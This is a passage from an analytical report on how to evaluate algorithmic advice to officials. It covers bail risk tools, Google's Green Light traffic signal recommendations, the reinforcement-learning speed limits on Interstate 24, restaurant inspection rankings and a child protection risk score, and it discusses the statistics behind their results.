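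| Tool alone compared with judge alone | Best case for the tool | Worst case for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | −50 | +50 |
| Wrongful detentions | +50 | +150 |
| Total errors | 0 | +200 |

Even in its best case, the tool makes 50 more wrongful detentions. Whether it misses more risks is unknown.

The real results are similar. For new crimes, following the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The difference in missed risks was generally not significant. The tool's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but not for the sample as a whole. The paper's abstract states that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse performance, which is a stronger claim than these bounds support.

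The ranking again depends on the weights. The judge does better than the tool if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At lower weights the data don't show which is better, and the tool isn't clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues report a threshold of 1.63 when the outcome is a missed court date and 0.35 when it is a violent crime. The low threshold for violent crime is unsurprising, since only about 5% of cases involved a new one. If violence is all that counts, most cash bail is unnecessary and a stricter tool is bound to score badly.

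The same bounds can be calculated for any system that can produce a recommendation from the files, even one not used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on the same inputs as the Public Safety Assessment. Following its recommendations would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, in every group they examined. Llama 3 is now several generations old, and it was given only a short list of facts about each defendant, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

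### Judges who override

A study of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States suggests the opposite. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges who can override an algorithm do better than the algorithm would alone. The city was among the first in the country to adopt a risk assessment for bail, and its judges see the algorithm's recommendation in a report on the defendant.

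Judges differ in leniency as well as skill. The researchers wanted to measure only skill, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 75% of defendants, they set the algorithm's cut-off to release the 75% with the lowest scores, then compare how many of the released people in each group miss court or get arrested again. A judge who overrides only because she is more lenient than the tool's designers will match the algorithm on this measure. She will do worse only if she is worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

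Selective labels are a problem again, because the judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. The researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a given cut-off, one judge releases 80% and 12% of those released misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and 13% misbehave. Extending the line suggests that 14% would misbehave if a judge released them all, which is the algorithm's estimated result at this cut-off. A judge who has the same overall release rate as the algorithm but a misconduct rate of 16% has done worse.

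By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case where someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent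 offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

These explanations are more tentative than the main result. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. Still, if six judges can beat the algorithm, a rule against overriding it would prevent useful overrides. A court could hardly identify these judges without a study like this one, because their backgrounds and experience are similar to those of the other judges, except that they are less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

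### Why the two studies can both be right

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different arrangements. The Dane County trial mainly compared judges deciding alone with judges who had advice. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had advice with the advice alone. Their judges always had the recommendation, so the study can't show whether it helped them. Advice could fail to make judges more accurate, as in Dane County, because they override it in the wrong cases.

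The studies disagree on whether a tool by itself beats a judge, and the cut-off may explain much of the disagreement. In Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the recommendations unchanged, so the tool's extra severity counted against it. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to remove differences in severity. A tool could rank defendants better than any judge and still score badly in a comparison like Ben-Michael and colleagues' if someone had set its cut-off too low.

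Matching the release rates also removes the dispute about how to weigh the two kinds of error, releasing someone who reoffends and detaining someone who would not have. If a judge and an algorithm release the same number of people from the same group, and fewer of those released by the algorithm reoffend, then the algorithm must also have detained fewer people who would not have reoffended. It makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better whatever the weights are. In Dane County the tool and the judge differed in severity, so which did better depended on how much weight each error was given.

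The two studies also involved different tools and decisions. The city developed its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times, so it may have suited them better than the Public Safety Assessment suited defendants in Dane County. The city's judges could detain people or choose from several forms of release, whereas the trial covered only cash bail and signature bonds. The city study counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, while the trial measured each outcome separately. The difference in how outcomes were counted probably matters least, since Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they separated them.

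Who made the decisions may matter more. The trial covered decisions on first arrests in one county. If the people making them were as good as the city's six best judges, that alone would reconcile the two sets of results.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They separate three questions that people often merge: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. The city's algorithm appears to predict well, and better than most judges, but its predictive performance can't show whether judges decide better with it.

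### Other ways to find out

Few public bodies will run a randomised trial, and most evidence about advisory systems comes from weaker designs.

Quasi-random assignment, the basis of the city study, lets researchers use existing records to make large-scale comparisons with algorithms that no court has adopted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used it to simulate a machine-learning model's bail decisions. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The design fails if assignment isn't really random. For example, if a supervisor gives the hardest files to her most experienced staff, those staff will look worst. Researchers must also extrapolate to defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained, since nobody observed how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they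 extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the remaining defendants. Those bounds are useful only because of the random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and allowed for every possibility about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

It also matters whether the official was pursuing the outcome the researchers measured. The law allows bail judges in that city to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fairly reliable. A sentencing judge may also care about punishment and deterrence. If researchers score her only on reoffending, they will count a sentence she chose for another lawful reason as a bad prediction.

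Sometimes an administrative accident creates a natural experiment. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This is good evidence that the recommendations influenced judges, but it doesn't show that the extra leniency was correct.

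When the right answer exists whatever the official decides, evaluators can avoid selective labels by using an independent benchmark value. A house has a market value whether or not the tax office has estimated it correctly, and researchers in Dakar used independent valuations as their benchmark. The benchmark has to be independent of both the machine and the official. Suppose a house is worth $100,000, but a property database overstates its floor area. The machine and the benchmark surveyor both rely on the database and arrive at $120,000, while an official who has seen the house says $105,000. The official is closest to the truth, but the evaluation records an error of $15,000 for her and none for the machine. Bail decisions have no such benchmark, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

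A before-and-after comparison is the easiest design to carry out. A public body compares results from the year before it introduced a system with results from the year after. Researchers used this design for the speed limits on Interstate 24. Anything else that changed in between can produce the difference. If police make a tenth fewer arrests because of budget cuts, a rearrest rate of 20% will fall to 18% even though defendants behave as before. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which typically rely on before-and-after data. It found that risk assessments were associated with somewhat less jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

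### Keeping a fair score

If a public body keeps a running score of its officials against its advisory system by counting how many overrides turned out well, the score will be unfair to lenient judges in bail cases. When a judge releases a defendant against the system's advice, the defendant's later conduct can show that she was wrong, but when she detains one against its advice, no one can observe what he would have done if released. The score should list those detentions as unknown, or give a range as the Dane County bounds do, instead of counting them as successes.

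It should also report missed risks and wrongful detentions separately. The legislature or the responsible department can then choose the weights and publish them before the results arrive. If the supplier chooses them afterwards, then in many datasets, including the invented one above, it can find a weight that makes its product look good.

Small samples also make it hard to tell who was right. Suppose the housing department from the previous section has 12 overrides in a month and the official was right in 8. That is weak evidence of good judgment, because someone tossing a coin would get 8 or more out of 12 about one time in five. Even much larger samples can be too small. In the invented bail example, with 1,000 cases in each half, the advice reduced errors by 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72 fewer errors to 52 more. The court would need around 40,000 cases in each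 half for a difference of 10 errors per 1,000 cases to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adjusting for what the files show about each defendant would reduce that number somewhat.

Checking more often doesn't solve this. If managers check the score every week and stop when one side is significantly ahead, they will eventually declare a winner by chance. They should fix the dates of their comparisons in advance, or use a statistical test designed for repeated looks.

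Outcomes also take time to appear. Suppose 2% of released defendants reoffend in each month after release, and a court installs a new version of its tool in May. By the end of June, about 10% of people released in January have reoffended over five months, compared with 2% of people released in May over one month. The new version looks five times safer, although the monthly rate is the same. For a fair comparison, every defendant should be followed for the same period, say six months, and anyone who hasn't completed it should be listed as pending.

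## Traffic signals and motorway speed limits

The published evidence on machine advice about traffic is weaker than it could be, mainly because the people running the systems did much of the measuring and because other changes happened at the same time. Traffic ought to be one of the easiest areas in which to judge such advice, because an engineer can find out whether she decided well much sooner than a bail judge can. If she retimes a junction and the queues grow, she will know within weeks and can put the old timings back.

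The cases with the most evidence are Google's Green Light, whose advice engineers can accept or reject, and a decision support system on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. The Tennessee system was originally meant to advise control-room staff but now sets speed limits itself.

### How Green Light produces a recommendation

Many traffic lights follow a timetable. A cycle is one full round of greens and reds, and a phase is the part of the cycle that serves a particular set of movements. Engineers traditionally base the timetable on counts of passing cars, which go out of date. Some signals adapt to traffic by themselves, but they are expensive. Aleksandar Stevanovic, a civil engineer interviewed for Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, estimates that they make up only 4 to 5% of signals in the United States.

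Green Light, which Google launched in 2023 and offers to cities for free, needs no new equipment. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the software uses the movements of phones that use Google Maps to infer the length of the signal cycle, how it divides green time, whether sensors trigger the lights and how neighbouring junctions coordinate. For example, if the cars waiting on one approach keep setting off at 90-second intervals, the cycle probably lasts 90 seconds. The software then models the traffic and looks for better timings.

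The recommended changes are usually small. One might move 5 seconds from phase 1 to phase 3. Another might change the offset, which is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 300 metres apart and cars travel at 10 metres per second, an offset of 30 seconds lets a group of cars pass both without stopping.

The engineer sees the recommendation on a dashboard and accepts or rejects it. Green Light is not connected to the signals, so she enters any new timings in the city's own system, which Google says can take as little as five minutes. A few weeks later the dashboard shows an impact report, with advice on whether to keep the change.

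In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, explains what engineers look for before they accept the software's recommendations. The software sometimes gets the signal phases wrong, especially where many roads meet, so the dashboard displays the inferred sequence for engineers to check. The software also doesn't account for everyone at the junction. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a longer cycle near a train station, which might help cars but would make pedestrians wait.

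If pedestrians arrive at a traffic signal at random and can set off during 20 seconds of each cycle, their average wait is (C − 20)² / 2C, where C is the cycle length in seconds. That is about 23 seconds for an 80-second cycle and 42 seconds for a 120-second cycle.

### Boston's reversals and Manchester's refusals

Boston began using Green Light in April 2024 and has since followed its recommendations at more than a quarter of the city's 900 junctions with signals. Franklin-Hodge reports that delay at the modified junctions fell by 13% on average. But engineers later reversed the changes at about a third of them, which would be at least 75 junctions, because traffic didn't improve or something got worse.

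Human reviewers evidently approved a lot of unhelpful advice, which was identified only through measurement on the street. Neither Franklin-Hodge nor the city's announcement of the expanded programme gives the number of recommendations that engineers initially rejected, so Boston has no public agreement rate. Such a rate would make the software look better than it is anyway, because it would count all the changes that were later reversed as agreement.

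The reversals also make the 13% harder to interpret, because it is probably too high if it covers only the changes that Boston kept. If 90 retimings had no effect, measured delay might still, by chance, rise 10% at 30 junctions, stay level at 30 and fall 10% at the other 30. If the city then undid the 30 that seemed to have made things worse, average measured delay at the remaining 60 would be down 5%.

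Some of Boston's gains came from fixing broken vehicle detectors and wrongly configured signal plans that Green Light had found at a number of junctions. A city that maintained its detectors well would gain less from the software.

Engineers working without advice make mistakes too, so their choices are an imperfect standard for judging an AI system's advice. Google's researchers examined changes to signal plans at more than 9,900 junctions in 10 cities over 40 days, and many of the changes increased delay, according to a summary on Google Research's project page. Some of these changes may have been accidental, and others may have served a purpose that the researchers didn't measure, such as protecting a crossing.

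In Manchester, the disagreement was mostly about what the signals should achieve. Transport for Greater Manchester, which runs the area's signals, told Scientific American that its engineers often ignored Google's recommendations. In many places they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential streets. Salford Media's *Greater Manchester trial will use Google AI to improve traffic flow* adds pedestrian priority to these aims. A recommendation that cuts stops for cars would undo these policies, even if the software had calculated the reduction correctly.

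Manchester's refusals are therefore weak evidence that Green Light predicts traffic badly. In a testimonial on Google's page, an analysis manager at the same transport authority praised it for finding opportunities his staff hadn't been able to see among 2,400 signals. The software may be good at finding junctions for engineers to review but poor at accounting for each junction's purpose. In a more ordinary disagreement, Seattle tried one of the recommended changes, found no net benefit and changed the lights back.

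### Who counted the stops

Google's best-known claim for Green Light is that it could cut stops by up to 30% and greenhouse gas emissions by up to 10%. WIRED, as quoted by HumanProgress, called these figures Google's "preliminary accounting" of traffic before and after the changes. A Google product manager told Scientific American that the results came from 70 junctions. The manager also said the company had picked its test junctions to avoid bus lanes, bike lanes, busy pedestrian crossings and similar complications, which are the ones that led Manchester's engineers to say no.

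The emissions figure is further from observation. Google fed its traffic data into an emissions model that treats every vehicle as the same type.

The percentages also depend on how bad the old timings were. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a similar tool in Birmingham, Michigan, and cut stops by as much as 30%. He gives the result little weight because the town's lights ran on fixed timings based on old car counts, and almost any update would have improved them. Most of Google's 70 junctions didn't have adaptive signals either.

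Boston has the nearest thing to an independent evaluation. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the city and INRIX, a traffic analytics company, found an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions. The city had changed 114 junctions by then. A 20% average reduction in unnecessary stops, reported by a source other than Google, is encouraging, but the announcement doesn't explain the method or mention any comparison with unchanged junctions. Boston was also making other changes. Its engineers carried out 81 conventional retimings in the same fiscal year, and they typically make over 1,000 live adjustments a month.

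A city could estimate the effect of the advice better, at little cost, by randomising when it acts on recommendations. Suppose its engineers accept 60 recommendations, choose 30 at random to put into effect immediately, and hold back the other 30 for two months. The difference in traffic delay between the two groups of junctions over those months estimates the effect of the advice, even if traffic across the city changes for other reasons. This method would also avoid the problem with reversals, provided that the engineers include every junction from the draw in the comparison.

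Vancouver's pilot of Green Light, Google's AI program for recommending traffic signal changes, began on 17 July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). The city keeps full control of its signals and decides which recommendations to adopt. It signed the agreement without a competitive tender because Green Light relies on Google's own map data and a closed machine-learning platform. The city can end the agreement with 60 days' notice.

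Vancouver also won't give Google its existing signal plans. This protects information about the city's infrastructure, but the software must then infer every plan from phone movements, and the engineers have to catch any it gets wrong. Google will both make the recommendations and measure their results. Because its platform is closed, which also raises a question of accountability, the city would need its own traffic counts to check those measurements.

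### Training software to set speed limits

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day between Nashville and its south-eastern suburbs, and morning rush-hour traffic regularly turns into stop-and-go waves. The danger is greatest at the back of the queue, where a driver doing 70 mph meets cars that have almost stopped. Tennessee put up 67 overhead gantries, about half a mile apart, along 17 miles of the road. Each can show a lower speed limit so that drivers slow down in stages before they reach the queue.

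Vanderbilt University's original proposal, *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Decision Support Tools for Integrated Corridor Management*, describes a tool that operations staff would use "to evaluate and recommend" traffic strategies in real time. The team intended to train it on data from the road, but construction ran late, so the developers used a traffic simulator instead.

In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe training the system in a simulation of seven miles of the interstate, with eight gantries and a busy on-ramp that caused a jam. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. A controller at each gantry receives the speed of traffic and the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor, both measured near the gantry and at the next one upstream. It also receives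 the limit that the next gantry downstream is about to show. The controller then picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

The developers trained the software by reinforcement learning. The reward penalises high limits in congested traffic, favours a smooth series of reductions before a queue, and favours high limits when the road is clear. All the controllers share one policy, so the developers could train it on eight controllers and copy it to all 67.

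From January 2024 the software ran on live road data without controlling any signs. This was close to shadow running, except that operators saw at least some of its choices. Daniel Work, one of the developers, said in a *New Scientist* article republished by Government Technology that everyone approved for five minutes, then began to disapprove, and that the software had "failed in the first 10 minutes".

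Work didn't say exactly which choices the operators disliked. But the episode shows an advantage of having experienced staff watch a test, since they could reject the software's behaviour before any driver saw it. A stored log would have contained the same mistakes, but somebody would have had to look for them.

The developers revised the software until its behaviour was satisfactory. The version that they put on the road surrounds the learned policy with fixed rules:

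- The limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. If a gantry shows 40, the one before it can show at most 50, so the software removes 60 and 70 from the options before the policy chooses.
- The limit should stay near the actual speed of traffic, so that drivers can make sense of it. If the policy picks 30 while cars are moving at 43 mph, the software raises the limit to 50, unless the 10 mph rule requires something lower.
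- No gantry may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road, or a lower maximum that operators have set for roadworks.
- A single gantry may not show a higher limit than the gantries on both sides of it. The software changes a sequence of 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50.

### From advising operators to posting limits

The learned policy took control of the signs on 8 March 2024. It sends speed limits to the control centre's traffic software, which checks them against the rules and posts them without needing an operator to approve each one.

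An operator probably could not review every decision. The system makes a new decision for each of 67 gantries every 30 seconds, or 134 a minute, and it made about 34 million in its first six months. Spending two seconds on each would take five people working at once. Although the system's name includes the words "decision support", on the scale of automation from the first section it is one that acts by itself while people watch.

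The new policy also replaced a simpler rule-based algorithm, not an official who chose limits by hand. Operators still log incidents, close lanes and set maximum speeds for special events. When the limits drop at an unusual time or place, some operators now point a camera there to check for a crash.

Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the policy's decisions took effect without correction by the rules. That figure excludes gantries with a lower legal maximum, where the policy repeatedly chooses 70 in light traffic and the software lowers it. With those gantries included, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Corrections are also more frequent at rush hour, when the choice of limit matters most. Even without the gantries that have lower maximums, 13.5% of eastbound rush-hour decisions needed correcting. Software makes all these corrections, so they are not overrides in the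 sense that applies to officials.

The system was also meant to give advice that people would have time to consider, such as diversion routes and new signal timings on the road parallel to the interstate. Construction delays on that road kept the diversion function out of the evaluation, so the published results provide evidence about automated speed limits but very little about advice.

The available evidence on advice comes from the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). Stantec, the consultancy that managed the project, also evaluated it. One of its measures of success was a "low percentage of suggested responses ignored". Stantec based its conclusion that the percentage was low on staff saying that the system routinely suggested what they expected. Only four people answered the survey,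 and the report gives no count of suggestions or refusals. Even with a proper count, the percentage would be a poor measure of success, because accepting a bad suggestion improves the score.

### Does the new policy give better warnings?

The most convincing result comes from comparing the learned policy with the algorithm it replaced. Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same traffic during 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy controlled the signs, and the old algorithm's choices were only logged. For every simulated driver who met traffic slower than 30 mph, they checked whether the gantry before the slow traffic would have shown 30. The learned policy gave this warning 88.6% of the time and the old algorithm 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

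The old algorithm was at a slight disadvantage because it responded to traffic that the new policy's speed limits had already influenced. This disadvantage seems unlikely to explain a gap of 14 percentage points.

These scores come from cameras that track individual vehicles on a four-mile stretch of the road. When Zhang and colleagues instead scored the learned policy using the same roadside radar that provides the policy's input data, the success rate rose to 98%. But if the radar misses a patch of slow traffic, neither the policy nor an evaluator using the same data can detect it.

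The policy also responds to an unexpected jam in under a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the old algorithm. The first entry in the control centre's records comes more than nine minutes after the jam begins, but operators may notice a crash before they log it, so this figure probably overstates their delay.

### What the crash figures can support

Better warnings might prevent crashes. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the speed-limit signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with those in the year after. They separated crashes that happened while the nearest gantry showed a reduced limit ("active") from those while it showed the normal maximum.

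| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Speed control inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total of these two rows | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

A secondary crash results from an earlier incident, typically when a driver runs into the queue behind it. The total hardly changed; it isn't in the published table but is the sum of the first two rows. The 26% reduction in the crash rate given in the paper's abstract apparently comes from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. This assumes that crashes would have risen by 12% everywhere without the signs.

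That reasoning depends on sorting the crashes correctly, and the researchers had to sort the two years differently. For the later year, they used logs of what the gantries showed. There were no such logs for the earlier year, so they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when it would have reduced the limit. If nothing changed and the later year's figures should have been 18.4 active and 23.9 inactive, putting 2.6 crashes a month in the wrong row would produce exactly the published numbers. There is no evidence that this happened, but an error of that size is quite possible with old sensor data.

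Chance could also explain the fall in active crashes, from about 221 to 190 over 12 months. If crashes occur independently, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Secondary crashes fell by half, from about 86 to 43, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance. But Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, put the fall in secondary crashes at only 13.8%. Their University of Tennessee study also had state funding.

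Traffic on Interstate 24 grew by 8% between 2022 and 2023. This makes a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret, but it doesn't count against the system, since more vehicles would normally mean more crashes. To account for the growth, the Tennessee Department of Transportation compared the road with two nearby interstates. Crashes rose by 13% on those roads and fell by 2% on Interstate 24. This is the best evidence that something on the corridor kept crashes down, provided that Interstate 24 would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other two.

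The evaluation can't show which change worked, because the gantries, lane-closure signs and variable limits were all introduced together in June 2023, after the state had upgraded the radar. The department didn't want to deprive drivers of possible benefits, so it never switched the system off to test its effect. Instead, it compared each stage of the introduction with the same dates in earlier years.

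| Stage | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes | Estimated cost of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs only (June to September 2023) | −18% | −17% | −30% |
| Rule-based decision support (September 2023 to February 2024) | −1% | 0% | −18% |
| Learned policy (March to December 2024) | −16% | −23% | +14% |

Rear-end crashes, the kind that queue warnings should prevent, fell most under the learned policy, which counts in its favour. But primary crashes fell slightly more in the first stage, before the decision support system was in use.

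The headline 14% reduction is an even worse measure of what AI achieved, because the learned policy controlled the signs for only 104 days of the "after" year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) still says in its full title that the AI system "led to" the reduction.

### Why the benefit-cost ratios differ

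The state's evaluation found that the project returned $4.98 in benefits for every dollar of capital cost. After running costs, the benefits are about $30.4 million a year. Over 15 years, discounted at 3.1% a year, they are worth $371 million, against capital costs of $74.5 million.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from avoided crashes, and 44% of that comes from avoiding one fatal crash a year, valued at $13.2 million. The evaluators inferred this because fatal crashes on Interstate 24 fell from about nine a year to eight, while the number on the other two roads stayed at seven. Numbers this small vary a good deal by chance. If the avoided fatal crash were not counted, the ratio would be 2.8.

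The saving in drivers' time depends just as much on the baseline. Delays cost drivers $38.2 million in the year after the signs went live. That is $10.9 million less than in 2022 but $14.5 million more than in 2021, when there was much less congestion. The evaluators compared that year with the average for the whole earlier period and found a saving of $1.6 million.

Gu and Han calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 1.13. They assumed a project life of 10 years and a discount rate of 7%, and estimated crash savings at $10.1 million a year, compared with the state's $29.8 million. Using their project life and discount rate in the state's calculation lowers its ratio from 4.98 to about 3.1. Using their crash savings as well lowers it to about 1.1. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many crashes the project prevented and how serious they would have been.

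Congestion got worse after the signs went live. Typical rush-hour delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound, although westbound traffic also grew by 10%. Gu and Han think the system's cautious settings probably explain why congestion now starts earlier and lasts longer. A road authority might reasonably accept some delay in return for fewer crashes, but that trade-off is a value judgement, and the weights in the software's reward partly determine it.

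Neither ratio measures the return on the AI alone. The decision support system cost $5.8 million, about 8% of the capital spending in the state's calculation, and most of the rest went on signs, sensors and construction. To find out what the learned policy adds, Tennessee could choose at random each week whether to run it or the old algorithm. Drivers would still get warnings throughout, so the department's objection to switching the system off wouldn't apply. Comparing crashes would be slow, because a 14% difference would take more than three years to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sudden braking at the back of queues would give a faster comparison because it is far more common, and the cameras along the road could already measure it.

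## Allocating inspections, casework and services

Tennessee never switched its speed-limit software on and off at random, so nobody knows how many crashes it prevented. There is better evidence from agencies that ration staff time, such as restaurant inspectorates that can visit only some restaurants and child protection teams that can investigate only some of the families reported to them. In Colorado, Peru and Switzerland, researchers randomised which cases came with machine help, and Sweden's booking system for jobseekers comes close to doing the same.

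The results vary a lot. A simple average of past violations beat Boston's restaurant inspectors, and a mediocre algorithm beat most Swedish caseworkers. But managers in Peru seem to have done better than the software that replaced them. Social workers in Colorado made better decisions with a risk score than without one, though they mostly used their own judgement.

### Boston's restaurant inspectors

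Boston employs 20 to 30 health inspectors and divides the city into 22 wards. The department aims to visit each restaurant at least twice a year, but the inspectors don't always have time, so they decide which to visit first.

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, tested two algorithms against the inspectors' judgement over eight weeks in early 2016. At the start of each two-week period, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank the restaurants in their wards by how soon they should visit them. The researchers then ranked the restaurants with each algorithm. The first used only the average number of violations at each restaurant's past inspections. The second used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and added data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, prices and opening hours. Each inspector received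 a single shuffled list of the top fifteen restaurants from each of the three rankings and chose which to visit.

The city assigns 1 point to a minor violation, such as standing water, 2 to a critical violation, such as fruit flies, and 5 to a direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration.

| Source of the ranking | Points per inspection | Share of top-ranked restaurants visited |
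|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' judgement | 8.2 | 61% |
| Average of past violations | 12.2 | 32% |
| Model with Yelp data | 12.7 | 31% |

Restaurants chosen using the algorithms' rankings had about 50% more violations, weighted by severity, than those officials chose. The Yelp data added very little, so a department could get most of the improvement with a spreadsheet, although the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the Yelp data.

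But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. Suppose an inspector makes 100 visits from a list split evenly between restaurants she chose and those with the worst averages. At the rates in the table, she would make about 66 visits to her own choices and 34 to the others, and find 956 points of violations. If she made all 100 visits to the restaurants with the worst averages, she would find 1,221 points, or 265 more. Using the Yelp data would add only another 49.

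This calculation assumes that the restaurants she skipped were as bad as the ones she visited. They may not have been, and nobody can check because the skipped restaurants have no inspection results, a problem known as selective labels. If inspectors chose the restaurants on the algorithms' lists that they already suspected, the ones they skipped would have produced fewer violations. Glaeser and colleagues found that a restaurant's position in a ranking made little difference to its violations, which is somewhat reassuring. But inspectors may also have used information that the ranking didn't include, such as what they had heard from a restaurant's neighbours.

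Inspectors who skipped a restaurant also weren't necessarily rejecting the advice. A list could have 45 names for about eleven days, and the department encourages inspectors to group visits to restaurants that are near each other. Glaeser and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including algorithm aversion, strong prior beliefs and different objectives.

The inspectors and the algorithms may have had different objectives, and this could matter a lot. Both algorithms ranked fewer chains and more restaurants with ethnic cuisine near the top than the inspectors did. Records of past violations contain only what inspectors wrote down, so if they looked harder in some kitchens than in others, the averages would reproduce that habit. The city may want inspectors to spread their visits more evenly, even though they would then find fewer violations per visit.

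### Child protection teams in Colorado

A child protection tool was also based on past records, but the staff had crucial information that the software lacked. In one of Colorado's largest counties, three or four teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families, and the others often never learn that anyone reported them.

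In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether a team could see a risk score for the children in a household. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the probability that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That probability is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. The county set no cut-off for investigating, so the tool made no recommendation.

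The model mainly used information about the family's past contact with child protection services, and workers could look up nearly all of it themselves. It did not use the new allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud before one member, usually the supervisor, could open the score. Teams did not have to use the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

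Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although teams investigated about the same share of families with or without it. Grimon and Mills give the 21% figure in their February 2026 version; the abstract they posted in February 2025 gave 29%.

Hospital records are a good outcome measure here because they exist whether or not anyone investigated the family, but they are a rough proxy for abuse, since most injured children have not been abused. Grimon and Mills therefore also combined six types of hospital visit, including injuries, preventable emergencies and visits related to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. They chose the six types before the trial but not the method of combining them, which makes a result so close to the usual significance threshold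 less convincing. They also report 60% fewer children in the worst 1% of the index, but that 1% is only about 47 children, and this analysis wasn't planned in advance either.

#### How the teams used the score

Teams investigated more of the children who would later show signs of harm in hospital records, and fewer of those in better health, whatever their scores. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

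For example, one family might have a long record and a score of 18, but investigators have already visited several times and the latest report is about an untidy kitchen. Another might have a score of 9, but a new adult has moved in and the toddler has bruises. The first child is more likely to end up in foster care, but the second may benefit more from a visit. The score measures only risk, so the team has to judge how much difference an investigation would make.

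The teams' notes support this explanation. When the score was available, workers seem to have talked more about family structure and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were greatest in complex cases, including those where workers had written that they were unsure. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the team from piecing together the family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation.

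State law also prevents teams from following the score alone. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no record and a low score. They should not investigate an allegation that falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a score of 20.

For the same reason, the county couldn't test the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed and concluded that workers using the score would probably do better than the score alone, both in finding harmed children and in treating groups fairly. This conclusion is less certain than the trial's main result because it depends on estimating what would have happened to children under decisions that nobody made.

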